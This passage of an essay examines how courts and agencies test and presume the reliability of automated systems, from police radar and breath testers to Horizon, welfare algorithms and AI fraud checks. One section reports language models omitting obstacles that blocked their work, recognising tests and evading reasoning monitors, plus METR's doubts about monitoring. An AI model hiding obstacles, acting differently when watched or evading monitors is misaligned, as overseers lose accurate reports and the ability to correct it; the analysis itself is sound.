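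English law requires public bodies to investigate whether an automated system may be biased. Under the Equality Act 2010, they must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges challenged the use of cameras that compared the faces of passers-by in Cardiff with a police watchlist. The Court of Appeal found that the force had breached its duty under the Act because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias.

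A witness from the vendor had said that the training data contained similar numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups, but the vendor kept the data secret. The court thought the secrecy commercially understandable. It still held that the force could not discharge its own duty by relying on the vendor's word, and that having officers check each match before acting on it was not enough either.

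In the force's figures for 290 alerts, 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% of those for men. These percentages could not show whether the software made more mistakes about women, because the force deleted the data of everyone who did not match and so did not know how many women and men the cameras had scanned. An agency that keeps records only of flagged claims would have the same problem.

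*Bridges* requires a public body to make reasonable inquiries, but not to prove that error rates are equal. The court set no sample size and did not find that the software was biased. A police force that had commissioned a proper test and found a small difference might well have complied. Testing is harder for the many agencies that don't record claimants' ethnicity. They may need to ask volunteers for that information and keep it separate from the files that officials use to decide claims.

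### Why tests of current AI models prove less

All these figures apply only if the agency uses the same system it tested and that system behaves in use as it did in the test. Neither is a safe assumption for current language models.

Developers replace their models every few months. OpenAI released two new ones in November 2026, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The new models also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An agency that had checked how GPT-6 Astra handled claims with missing payslips could not assume that a newer model would handle them the same way.

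OpenAI also found that extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. So the thing to test is the model together with its instructions, and changing either one calls for a new test. The contract should let the agency stay on the version it tested until it has tested the next. (Even then, drift can change the error rate.)

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. According to OpenAI's system card, its published account of a model's tests and risks, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes the card's finding that the model was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently outside it. If it does, a larger sample doesn't help, because 2,995 recognisable tests measure only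 how the model behaves when it can recognise a test. Real claims in their usual format, with typing errors and blurry scans left in, are less likely to reveal the test than cases a vendor has written for the purpose.

In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A judge with only the public report would have had too favourable a picture. A defendant who could read the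 DNA program's validation studies but not its code would be in a similar position.

METR's doubts show why an agency with the burden of proof should not offer a developer's general safety report as evidence that its fraud check works. The developer wrote that report about different dangers and never tested the model on the agency's claims. The doubts don't show that a language model would be bad at checking payslips, because ruling out catastrophic misalignment is much harder than counting wrongly flagged claims.

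## What happened when courts presumed machines reliable

Once courts have accepted an instrument often enough, they stop asking for proof that it works and presume that it worked properly unless someone shows otherwise. Courts apply this presumption of reliability to watches and scales every day. It saves a lot of time, but it requires the person accused on the machine's evidence to find the fault, and that person usually knows the least about the machine.

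### Police radar

On 2 February 1954, a bus driver named Dantonio passed a radar set that New Jersey troopers had placed on a station wagon beside the Turnpike, where the speed limit was 60 mph. The needle showed 69 or 70, and the troopers charged him with driving at 66. They had checked the set by driving past it themselves. It read 75 when one trooper's speedometer showed 75, and 86 when another's showed 89. An electrical engineer testified that the set was accurate to within 2 mph, and that bad placement or a weak power supply would make it read too low.

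In *State v. Dantonio* (1955), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a speeding conviction and told lower courts that they no longer needed an engineer to explain radar. Police only had to show that they had set up and tested the device properly. The court relied on technical articles that agreed radar was accurate, and noted that almost 500 police departments in 43 states used it. A reading was still only evidence for the judge to weigh, and drivers could challenge it. Arkansas courts also came to accept radar, like photographs and X-rays, without an expert to explain it.

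By the 1970s police could run radar from a moving car. This kind of radar measures how fast the patrol car and an oncoming car are closing on each other, then subtracts the patrol car's own speed, which it measures against the roadside. If there is a slow truck ahead, the radar may measure the patrol car's speed against the truck instead. Suppose an officer drives at 60 mph behind a truck doing 20, and a car approaches at 50. The closing speed is 110. The radar should subtract 60, but it subtracts 40 and shows the oncoming driver doing 70. An officer who compares that 40 with her speedometer will notice the mistake.

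In a Wisconsin case, *State v. Hanson* (1978), the officer had received one hour of training and had not made that comparison. The appeal court imposed conditions on such evidence, including a trained officer, a check of the patrol car's speed, and a test of the radar set soon after the arrest by some means other than its own internal calibration.

A better-known challenge followed in Florida in 1979, when Judge Alfred Nesbitt of Dade County heard nine days of testimony about police radar in *State v. Aquilera*. Nobody disputed the physics of radar, but Nesbitt excluded the readings because the state had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that the devices were reliable as police were using them. His order, reprinted in the North Carolina Legislative Research Commission's *Police Traffic Radar* (1980), lists errors that include heater fans, police radios, heat build-up and doubt about which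 car the set had measured. It does not list the error that made the case famous, a tree that radar had supposedly recorded as moving. Raub (1981), in *Moving Radar*, attributes the "moving trees" to stray radio transmissions.

Raub, writing for the Illinois police, argued that Nesbitt had found improper use rather than inaccurate radar. That reading is generous to radar, because Nesbitt also urged the state to hire independent engineers to set stricter specifications. Federal tests partly supported both men. *Police Traffic Radar* (1980), a paper from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, reports that the National Bureau of Standards tested one or two units of each of the six models from the hearing. The slow-truck problem affected five of the six models, and heat build-up affected none. The Bureau concluded that a skilled operator could avoid the errors. But NHTSA found that some officers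 had less than an hour of training, and that poor training had often led police to think radar infallible.

Courts accepted a parked radar set in 1955, and many then extended that acceptance to a device that could fail in new ways. A New Jersey judge was more careful in the 1990s, when police wanted to use laser speed guns. According to Police Magazine, he required new proof, and the police compared laser readings with two other methods on 1,908 targets.

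Florida's legislature passed a law on radar evidence in 1980. The current version, Florida Statutes' *Radar speed-measuring devices; speed detection systems; evidence, admissibility* (2024), requires the officer to have completed a state training course and to judge by eye that the car is speeding, so the radar only confirms what the officer already suspected. Since 2023 the law has also admitted readings from automated systems in school zones, without an officer watching the road. These systems must instead test themselves at least every 30 days, and the police must log the results and run an independent calibration test every year. Courts can see both the log and the calibration results.

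### Principle, device and use

Through the radar cases, courts learned to ask separately whether a machine's principle was sound, whether the particular device was working, and whether its operator used it properly. The North Carolina Legislative Research Commission and Raub both describe the law in roughly these terms.

A court can settle the principle behind radar once for all later cases, because the physics does not change. It cannot do the same for whether a particular radar set was working or was used correctly, because a working set can later fail and an operator can skip a step.

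For the fraud check, the principle is that patterns in past claims help to predict fraud. Whether the system was working depends on the version installed, the data it received that day and whether its error rate had changed since it was tested. Proper use means that officials treated a flag as the agency had approved, for example as a reason to ask for payslips. A vendor's validation study can support the principle, but it provides little evidence that the system worked and was used properly in a particular claimant's case.

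### A breath tester's source code

Breath tests come closer than radar to deciding a case by themselves. In New Jersey, a result over the limit is enough to convict a driver, even if nobody saw any bad driving. The state's highest court accepted the older breathalyzers in *Romano v. Kimmelman* (1984), provided that the instrument was in working order and a qualified operator used it according to accepted procedures (quoted in NJ Criminal Defense Law Blog, *Breath Testing Devices*).

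Those machines eventually wore out and nobody made spare parts. The state chose a replacement, the Alcotest 7110, made by Draeger, and twenty drivers challenged it. The New Jersey Supreme Court appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, to hear evidence on the new breath tester rather than assume it was as good as the old one. After he had heard four months of testimony, the court sent the case back to him so that the defence could examine the source code. The order for that review, *State v. Chun*, gave an independent software house 90 days to report.

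In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted the Alcotest as generally reliable but ordered changes.

| Problem | What the court ordered |
|---|---|
| When a driver gave a third breath sample, the final result could be wrong | Correct the code, and recalculate affected results |
| The machine could not detect a catastrophic error and shut down | Turn that function back on |
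| The software let two samples differ by twice the proper margin | Reprogram it, and stop using results outside the margin as sole proof of guilt |
| Fuel cells inside the machine weaken with age | Recalibrate every six months instead of every year |
| Some women over 60 could not blow the required 1.5 litres | Lower their minimum to 1.2 litres |

The wrong final result came from a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a section of memory than fits there. This happened only when the first two samples disagreed and the operator took a third, so a validation study in which most people's first two samples agreed could easily have missed it. The machine printed every individual measurement correctly, which let the state work out the right result afterwards. The state could not have done this if the machine had printed only "over the limit".

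The review also favoured the manufacturer in some ways. It found few actual errors, and the court dismissed the defence's remaining complaints about the programming as stylistic or theoretical. Reading the code therefore gave the court better grounds for trusting the machine than it had before. (Thirteen years later, an appeals court in the same state ordered similar access to the code of DNA software.)

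The court then set conditions for every future case. Prosecutors had to give the defence twelve documents about the machine and its calibration, and the operator had to be available to testify. Draeger had to offer defence lawyers training like that given to the state. The machine had to print its software version on each report, and the state had to announce any change to the software. The case took more than two years, but later defendants did not need to repeat it.

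### The skipped thermometer

The six-monthly calibration still depended on someone following the procedure correctly. It uses an alcohol solution heated to 34°C, roughly the temperature of human breath. A police coordinator checks the temperature with a thermometer whose accuracy is traceable to the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In 2016 prosecutors charged Marc Dennis, who calibrated machines in five counties, with skipping this check and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure.

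Police had used the machines he calibrated to test 20,667 people. More than 13,000 of those cases had ended in a finding of guilt, according to an order of the New Jersey Supreme Court (2019).

The state argued that the thermometer was redundant because two other probes also measured the temperature, no other state using the Alcotest required the extra check, and a bad calibration would escape notice only if ten things went wrong at once. Joseph Lisa, the retired judge who heard the evidence, found that three fairly minor errors would be enough. Draeger had made and calibrated both of the other probes, so the thermometer was the only check on temperature that did not come from the manufacturer.

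The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018) adopted these findings and ruled the results inadmissible. The state lost because it had the burden of proving that the results were reliable, and nobody could say how inaccurate the other probes might be. The court did not find that any particular driver's result was wrong. If drivers had needed to prove that their own results were wrong, most of the convictions would probably have stood.

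Cassidy had pleaded guilty based on the Alcotest result alone. She died before the court vacated her conviction. The state had waited about a year to notify affected drivers, so the court relaxed the five-year limit on reopening cases. It also recommended that coordinators write down the thermometer reading each time, which would make a skipped check easier to spot. The New Jersey Supreme Court was still dealing with the consequences in *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024).

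### Withheld failures in Massachusetts

In Massachusetts, the Office of Alcohol Testing did record failed calibrations of breath testers, but it hid them. When defence lawyers challenging a later Alcotest model obtained a court order for its calibration records, the office handed over the successful ones and withheld about 400 others, many of which showed failures. A judge who saw only the disclosed records would naturally conclude that the machines always passed.

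In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the state's highest court called the office's misconduct egregious. It excluded from future trials the results of machines calibrated between June 2011 and April 2019, by which time the office had outside accreditation. About 27,000 people could ask to reopen their cases without proving the misconduct again, but those who had pleaded guilty still had to show a reasonable probability that they would not have done so had they known about it.

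Both states used machines from the same manufacturer. The basic science withstood challenge in both, but the evidence that officials had maintained the machines did not. A court that presumes an instrument was working is therefore presuming that officials maintained it and kept reliable records.

### The Post Office and its accounts

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once barred prosecutors in England from using a statement in a computer-produced document unless they showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate.

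The requirement to prove that a computer was working properly was less demanding than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords allowed a store detective to give this proof for a shop's tills. The requirement could also lead courts into pointless arguments. In one drink-driving case, a lower court rejected a breath test because the machine's clock was wrong by more than an hour, though this did not affect the alcohol reading. The House of Lords reinstated the conviction.

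In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It thought that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. The repeal took effect in April 2000 and left courts with the older common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless evidence showed otherwise.

At about the same time, the state-owned Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in thousands of branches, most of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster make it up, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon. The Post Office itself brought most of these cases.

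Horizon's errors were hard to spot, because a false shortfall looked exactly like missing cash, and they did not come from bad typing. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case brought by 555 claimants, most of them former sub-postmasters, Justice Peter Fraser found that bugs had caused shortfalls and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office had resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of thousands of known errors.

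The Post Office's expert had argued that bugs were too rare, among millions of monthly accounts, to explain the claimants' losses. This repeats the base-rate mistake, because a low error rate across all accounts is weak evidence about what caused the shortfalls. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one set of accounts in a thousand. The software is right 99.9% of the time, but it still produces 120 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 60, the software is responsible for two-thirds of the shortfalls.

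In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had treated each shortfall as a real loss and left the accused to prove otherwise. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

Section 69 might not have prevented these convictions even if it had not been repealed. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them. When Seema Misra stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000, the prosecution called a Fujitsu engineer, who defended the system, rather than relying on the presumption alone. Her own expert complained that he could not get the data he needed, but the judge refused to stop the trial. She went to prison while pregnant. Access to Fujitsu's error log would have helped Misra much more than section 69, which would have required a witness like the engineer the Post Office already had.

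The burden of proof could also shift without any special rule about computers. In 2007 a High Court judge held that Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster without a lawyer, had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He could not, and the judgment left him owing about £26,000 plus £321,000 in legal costs.

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice consulted on changing the presumption, which was still law when the consultation closed. The ministry distinguished evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, from evidence that a device merely records, such as photographs and text messages. It put breath-test readings in the second group. That classification is doubtful given what New Jersey found in the Alcotest's code, although Britain has separate rules for approving breath testers.

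### When a presumption is defensible

Despite Horizon, there is a good case for presuming machines reliable. The Florida radar hearing produced more than 2,000 pages of testimony and arguments, and no traffic court could repeat that for every driver. The judges in Dantonio also had road deaths in mind, and noted that accidents on the Turnpike had injured 86 people in the previous month. Most machines work most of the time. If the law demanded full proof in every case, courts would probably end up accepting routine certificates that nobody read.

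The better way to save money is to examine the machine thoroughly once, as New Jersey did, and then require cheap records in each case. The presumption should cover only the version the court examined, and it should depend on how the machine is known to fail. In *Dantonio*, every error anyone suggested would have made the reading too low, so drivers had little to fear from the presumption. The fraud check's errors instead hurt honest people with irregular pay.

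The records have to include the system's failures. After *Bates*, a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known errors and its history of changes. That party would have to prove reliability in more detail only if those records raised doubts. Disclosure would take little extra work for a well-run system, because its operator should already have the records.

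Periodic recalibration needs a standard that the vendor does not control. For the fraud check, that means retesting it on a fresh random sample of claims that officials have investigated. If the drift in the earlier example began just after a yearly test, the system would wrongly flag an extra 2,940 people before the next one. Testing every six months would halve that number.

The accused person also needs the data in time to use it. A right to rebut the presumption does little to help someone who learns about the error log ten years after pleading guilty. A benefit claimant would need data including the income figures behind the flag, the software version and its recent test results, free of charge and before the payments stop.

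Even if the fraud check met all these conditions and a court presumed that it had worked as designed, the agency would still have to prove the fraud. A radar reading above the limit is direct evidence of speeding, but most of the people the fraud check flags are honest even when it works correctly.

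## Giving people notice, reasons and a way to contest

If the fraud check flags an honest claimant, she can often clear herself with a few payslips, but only if she knows what the agency suspects and has someone to send them to before her rent is due. The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process, or fair procedure, and courts treat a benefit that someone already receives as a kind of property.

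### The three factors in Mathews

The usual test of how much procedure is enough comes from the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency collected new medical reports and wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended, giving its reasons and offering him time to send more evidence. Eldridge disputed its account of his back trouble and replied that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency stopped the benefits, and he could have a hearing only afterwards.

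Eldridge argued that the hearing had to come first. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required one before an agency could stop welfare payments. The recipient had to get notice of the detailed reasons and a chance to confront witnesses and speak to an impartial decision-maker. In Eldridge's case the Court weighed three factors:

1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to take it wrongly, and how much more procedure would reduce that risk
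3. what the extra procedure would cost the government, in money and administrative work

Eldridge lost 6–2. The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, are not based on financial need, and that the decision usually depends on doctors' reports, which a hearing would do little to improve. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that after the payments stopped, the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and were all sleeping in one bed.

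Agencies can easily read too much into the government's win in Mathews v. Eldridge. Before his benefits stopped, Eldridge had received written reasons, could see the agency's evidence and had a chance to respond. An agency that stops payments as soon as its software flags a claim, and explains why only later, gives people less protection than Eldridge had.

The fraud check is also closer to *Goldberg* than to *Mathews*. If the benefit is for people on low incomes, a claimant who loses it may have nothing else to live on. Fraud depends on what the claimant knew and intended, which doctors' reports like those in *Mathews* cannot settle, and 72% of the check's flags are wrong.

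### What it costs to check every flag

Suppose an official reviews all 6,800 flags, at $40 each, before the agency stops any payments. The reviews cost $272,000 a year. If they catch 80% of the 4,900 false flags, 3,920 people keep their payments. If each wrongly stopped payment costs a claimant $1,500, the reviews save claimants $5.88 million.

The agency may not know its false-flag rate, but here it hardly matters:

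| False-flag rate | Flags to review | Cost of review | Saved for honest claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,860 | $154,400 | $2.35 million |
| 5% | 6,800 | $272,000 | $5.88 million |
| 10% | 11,700 | $468,000 | $11.76 million |

The 80% could also be far too optimistic, but at a 5% false-flag rate, the reviews still cover their cost if they catch only 182 false flags, or 3.7%.

This calculation leaves out some costs of reviewing. Fraudulent claimants keep collecting while they wait for a decision. If each of the 1,900 gets an extra $500, that adds $950,000, and the total cost is still about a fifth of the savings. Reviewers will also approve some fraudulent claims by mistake.

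More of the omitted considerations favour the claimants than the agency. The agency can repay $1,500 six months later, but it cannot undo an eviction caused by the delay. The reviewers miss 980 false flags, and the people wrongly flagged still need an appeal. Under the *Mathews* test, courts judge a procedure by how it works in typical cases, so it can pass while failing the same group of casual workers every year. Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar, objected soon after the decision that the test also overlooks dignity. People have an interest in being heard even when a hearing would not change the result.

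The agency pays for the reviews, but the claimants benefit from them. An agency that counts every stopped payment as money saved would record the $5.88 million as a loss.

### Idaho: a notice without the reason

Idaho used software to set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor recorded how much help each person needed with tasks like eating and using the toilet. The software started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. In one woman's case, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

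In 2011 the state sent notices of reduced budgets. People who lost money got copies of the assessment and the calculation, but no explanation of why the new figure was lower than the previous year's. The state then tried a new form of notice, which Judge Lynn Winmill also rejected, in a 2014 ruling quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014). The new notice gave only a general explanation that "several factors may have affected" the budget, without identifying which ones had affected that person's.

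The lawsuit also gave the plaintiffs' lawyers access to the budget software. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016), they found that the state had started with 3,512 records but could use only 733 to build the tool, because so many were wrong or incomplete. One record gave a participant's budget as $24 million. The state's own staff estimated that the tool set budgets too low for up to 15% of people. They knew they should recalibrate it every year but had not, and had never checked how many people's budgets were too low.

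At first, a person could ask an official to reconsider the software's figure, and officials raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. This shows that the step was catching many errors, but not that 62% of all budgets were wrong, since people with a good case were presumably more likely to ask. The state later abolished the step. In the appeals that remained, managers could raise a budget only if the person's health and safety required it, and the hearing officer could not change a budget at all.

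Winmill held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The group, which brought the case, says on its page about *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state agreed in 2016 to develop a new system but has not yet introduced a fair one. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outsider who helps the judge, to speed up the process.

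### Arkansas: a rule nobody announced

Arkansas law requires a state agency to publish a proposed rule and let people comment on it. When the Department of Human Services replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm for setting care hours, its public notice about the care programme did not mention the algorithm. The algorithm cut the hours of the people who sued by an average of 43%. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order that blocked the cuts for them while the case continued. In 2018 the trial judge ruled that the department had adopted the algorithm unlawfully because it had not given the public proper notice.

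Comments from the public might have exposed errors in the algorithm that no individual letter would, so the lack of proper notice mattered even though the department could publish one and adopt the same algorithm again. *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a case in which the algorithm reduced an amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems". A home-care nurse who saw that rule in a draft would probably have objected right away, but the amputee could appeal only after losing the care.

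### Houston: a score nobody could check

Houston's school district rated teachers partly on how much their pupils' test scores had improved compared with a statistical prediction, and the teachers knew they could lose their jobs because of these ratings. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings and kept its software secret. The district had no way to check the ratings.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim over their ratings to go to trial. A typing mistake or a fault in the code could make a rating wrong, and the teacher could not tell. Each rating also depended on other teachers' data. The district told teachers that it would not correct a mistake in one rating, because doing so would require rerunning the analysis for everyone, at considerable cost, and might change other teachers'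 ratings.

The court rejected the argument that the ratings were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions. A public body may lawfully use a crude measure, but people must be able to check whether it applied that measure correctly to them. The court also saw no need to make SAS reveal its secrets, because the district could stop using the ratings to dismiss people if a fair procedure was impossible without that information. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of ratings they could not verify.

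That solution is useful for an agency buying fraud-detection software, because the vendor may keep its code secret and the agency may still use the flags to decide which claims an official reviews first. However, the agency cannot use a flag that cannot be checked as its reason for stopping payment.

### South Africa: an appeal that repeats the error

The largest of these disputes, over South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, is still before the courts. South Africa introduced the grant in May 2020 for adults whom the pandemic had left without an income. It began at R350 a month and is now R370, about $23. To qualify, a person must have less than R624 a month. The government has estimated that 18.3 million people might be eligible, and about 8 million receive the grant.

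From April 2022, people could apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then checked their details automatically. It searched government databases for signs of other support, such as unemployment insurance, student aid or tax records, and asked banks how much money had gone into each applicant's account that month. If the total exceeded the limit, SASSA refused the grant for that month, and if the two checks disagreed, the bank's figure took precedence.

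A bank deposit is a poor measure of income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that it could be a loan, or money the applicant received for someone else. Suppose a woman with no income lets a neighbour who has no bank account receive R700 in wages through hers. She loses the grant even though every figure the bank reports is correct. Robodebt's averaging went wrong in much the same way.

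She could appeal online within 90 days, but the regulations did not allow her to submit evidence she had not included in her application. The application form had no place to upload a letter from the neighbour. The people deciding the appeal would therefore see the same R700 without any explanation of it.

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the rules, and the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025) sets out their evidence. They relied on a 2021 research report which suggested that the databases were one to two years out of date and that SASSA was wrongly rejecting 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million. The rejection figure was an estimate from old employment data, not a count of actual errors. Approved applications also fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and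 April 2022, but the government had tightened the income limit at the same time, so the automated checks cannot explain the whole drop.

The National Treasury, which joined the case to defend the rules, argued that no other method could verify people's means as reliably and that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud. It said a wider appeal process could deal with wrongful refusals. By the hearing, the government had conceded that the existing appeal process was too narrow.

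Judge Leonard Twala ruled for the two organisations on 23 January 2025. He agreed that the state may use safeguards to keep ineligible people out, but held that they must be reasonable and fair. He struck down the online-only rule, the two automated checks, and the ban on new evidence in appeals. He ruled that only regular payments count as income, and ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit. Both sides had accepted that the databases were unreliable, and Twala found it absurd to expect poor applicants to keep the government's own records up to date. He also found that the state was using the checks to limit the number of recipients and save money.

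Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the two organisations now put the databases' rate of wrongful exclusion at 33% and say that 99% of appeals fail.

A system that wrongly excludes a third of eligible people should produce many appeals that deserve to succeed, so SASSA's 99% rejection rate is strong evidence that its appeals are unfair. The rate alone would not prove this, because nearly every appeal should fail if SASSA made hardly any mistakes. In Idaho, by contrast, 62% of reconsidered budgets went up. The two programmes are very different, but one likely reason is that the Idaho officials could look at the person's needs afresh. Under the *Mathews* test, an appeal on the same data has almost no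 value as additional procedure, however little it costs. The 80% catch rate in the fraud check example depends on the reviewers seeing something that the software did not.

*Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) describes the government's arguments on appeal. Its lawyers said that wrongly excluded people could appeal and have their information corrected, and that replacing the automated process with human decisions for some 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". This is a serious objection to having officials read every application, but a weaker one to letting rejected applicants send in a document, because officials would need to read only the disputed cases. When the judges asked why people who could not afford a phone could not get help at SASSA's offices, the lawyers pointed to self-help kiosks and call centres.

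The court had still not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the SRD grant until March 2028 and is waiting for the judgment before it completes a permanent replacement.

### How much explanation is enough

European courts have dealt more directly with what an agency must reveal about its system. Three rulings differ on this, mainly because the people seeking disclosure needed different things.

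The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to identify people who might be committing fraud by combining records on taxes, benefits, housing and other matters. Investigators then received a risk report on those people. The state did not publish the risk model or its indicators, and it did not have to tell people about the reports on them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but with so little information, neither the court nor the people concerned could verify how the system worked or whether it discriminated against poorer neighbourhoods, where the state had used it. The state did not appeal.

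The Dutch government had argued that publishing the indicators would help people evade them. The fraud check raises the same problem, because if the agency announced that it flags anyone who reports exactly the same income for six months, fraudsters would start to vary their figures. But this risk justifies withholding the list only from the public. A claimant can receive the one or two facts that led to her flag, and a judge or independent auditor can examine the full model in private.

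The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this meant an explanation, in a form the customer could understand, of the procedure and principles that had actually determined the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be suitable. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

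For the fraud check, such an explanation might read, "We flagged your claim because your employer reported wages of 1,900 for March. We would not have flagged it if the figure had been below 1,200." An honest claimant whose employer paid two months' wages together would know at once what had gone wrong. The right is limited to decisions made solely by automated means, although the Court had already ruled in the SCHUFA case that a score can be such a decision if someone else relies on it heavily. An explanation of one result also cannot reveal a mistake in the program that affects everybody.

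To contest an automated decision, somebody may have to examine the program itself. In Spain, software called BOSCO determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a transparency group, found that the software was rejecting some eligible people, including some on widows' pensions, and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, and two courts upheld the refusal on grounds of intellectual property and security. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overruled them and ordered the government to give Civio access. It held that citizens' right to public information covers the programs a government uses to decide on their rights, and that intellectual property could not justify complete secrecy in this case.

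BOSCO's source code is of little use to a pensioner who wants her discount, but Civio can compare it with the law on behalf of everyone who has applied, much as defence experts have done with DNA software in criminal trials. The comparison should be fairly simple because BOSCO applies fixed rules.

Not every court would order the same disclosure. *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards* (della Cananea, 2026) compares how different legal systems would treat a request for an algorithm's source code from a highly ranked teacher whom the algorithm had sent to a distant school. The legal systems differed considerably, particularly on intellectual property. Italy's highest administrative court has accepted full automation of such procedures while insisting on transparency and accountability.

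### Germany's voting computers

The most demanding standard comes from a ruling on elections. In 2005 about 2 million Germans voted on Nedap computers that recorded their votes only in electronic memory. Joachim and Ulrich Wiesner challenged the result. On 3 March 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that using these computers had been unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge.

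A federal institute had tested sample machines, and the government had approved them. The court held that these checks could not replace checking by citizens. It let the election result stand because it had no evidence that the machines had miscounted. It also did not rule out voting computers that produce something people can check, such as a paper record of each vote.

Robodebt's simple averaging would have passed a test like this if the agency had published the method, so a system can be easy to check and still be unlawful. A statistical fraud model would fail the test, and under the German standard no amount of expert testing could make up for that failure.

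Applying the standard to every public decision would probably go too far. Votes are secret, so once the computer has stored them, no voter can find out whether it counted hers correctly. But a benefit claimant knows what she earned, so if the agency shows her the figures it used, she can check the most important step herself, even if she could never follow the model. An agency could therefore adopt part of the German rule by making sure that a claimant can check the data about her and the grounds for stopping her payments without an expert, while experts check the flagging model.

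### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can now produce fluent reasons for any decision in seconds. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's unemployment agency to use one in appeals. The model would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend a result and write the analysis. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The agency hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

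There is a reasonable case for accepting such reasons. Officials have always signed texts that assistants drafted, and nobody treats those as invalid. Once a referee adopts a draft, the agency has to defend it, and a claimant can challenge its factual or legal errors whoever wrote it. People also invent reasons for decisions they made on instinct. The legal scholar Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale quotes, even defends some rubber-stamping as a way for overloaded officials to reach decent decisions without excessive time or expense. A claimant may also prefer getting a clear ruling within a week to waiting a year for one the referee wrote personally.

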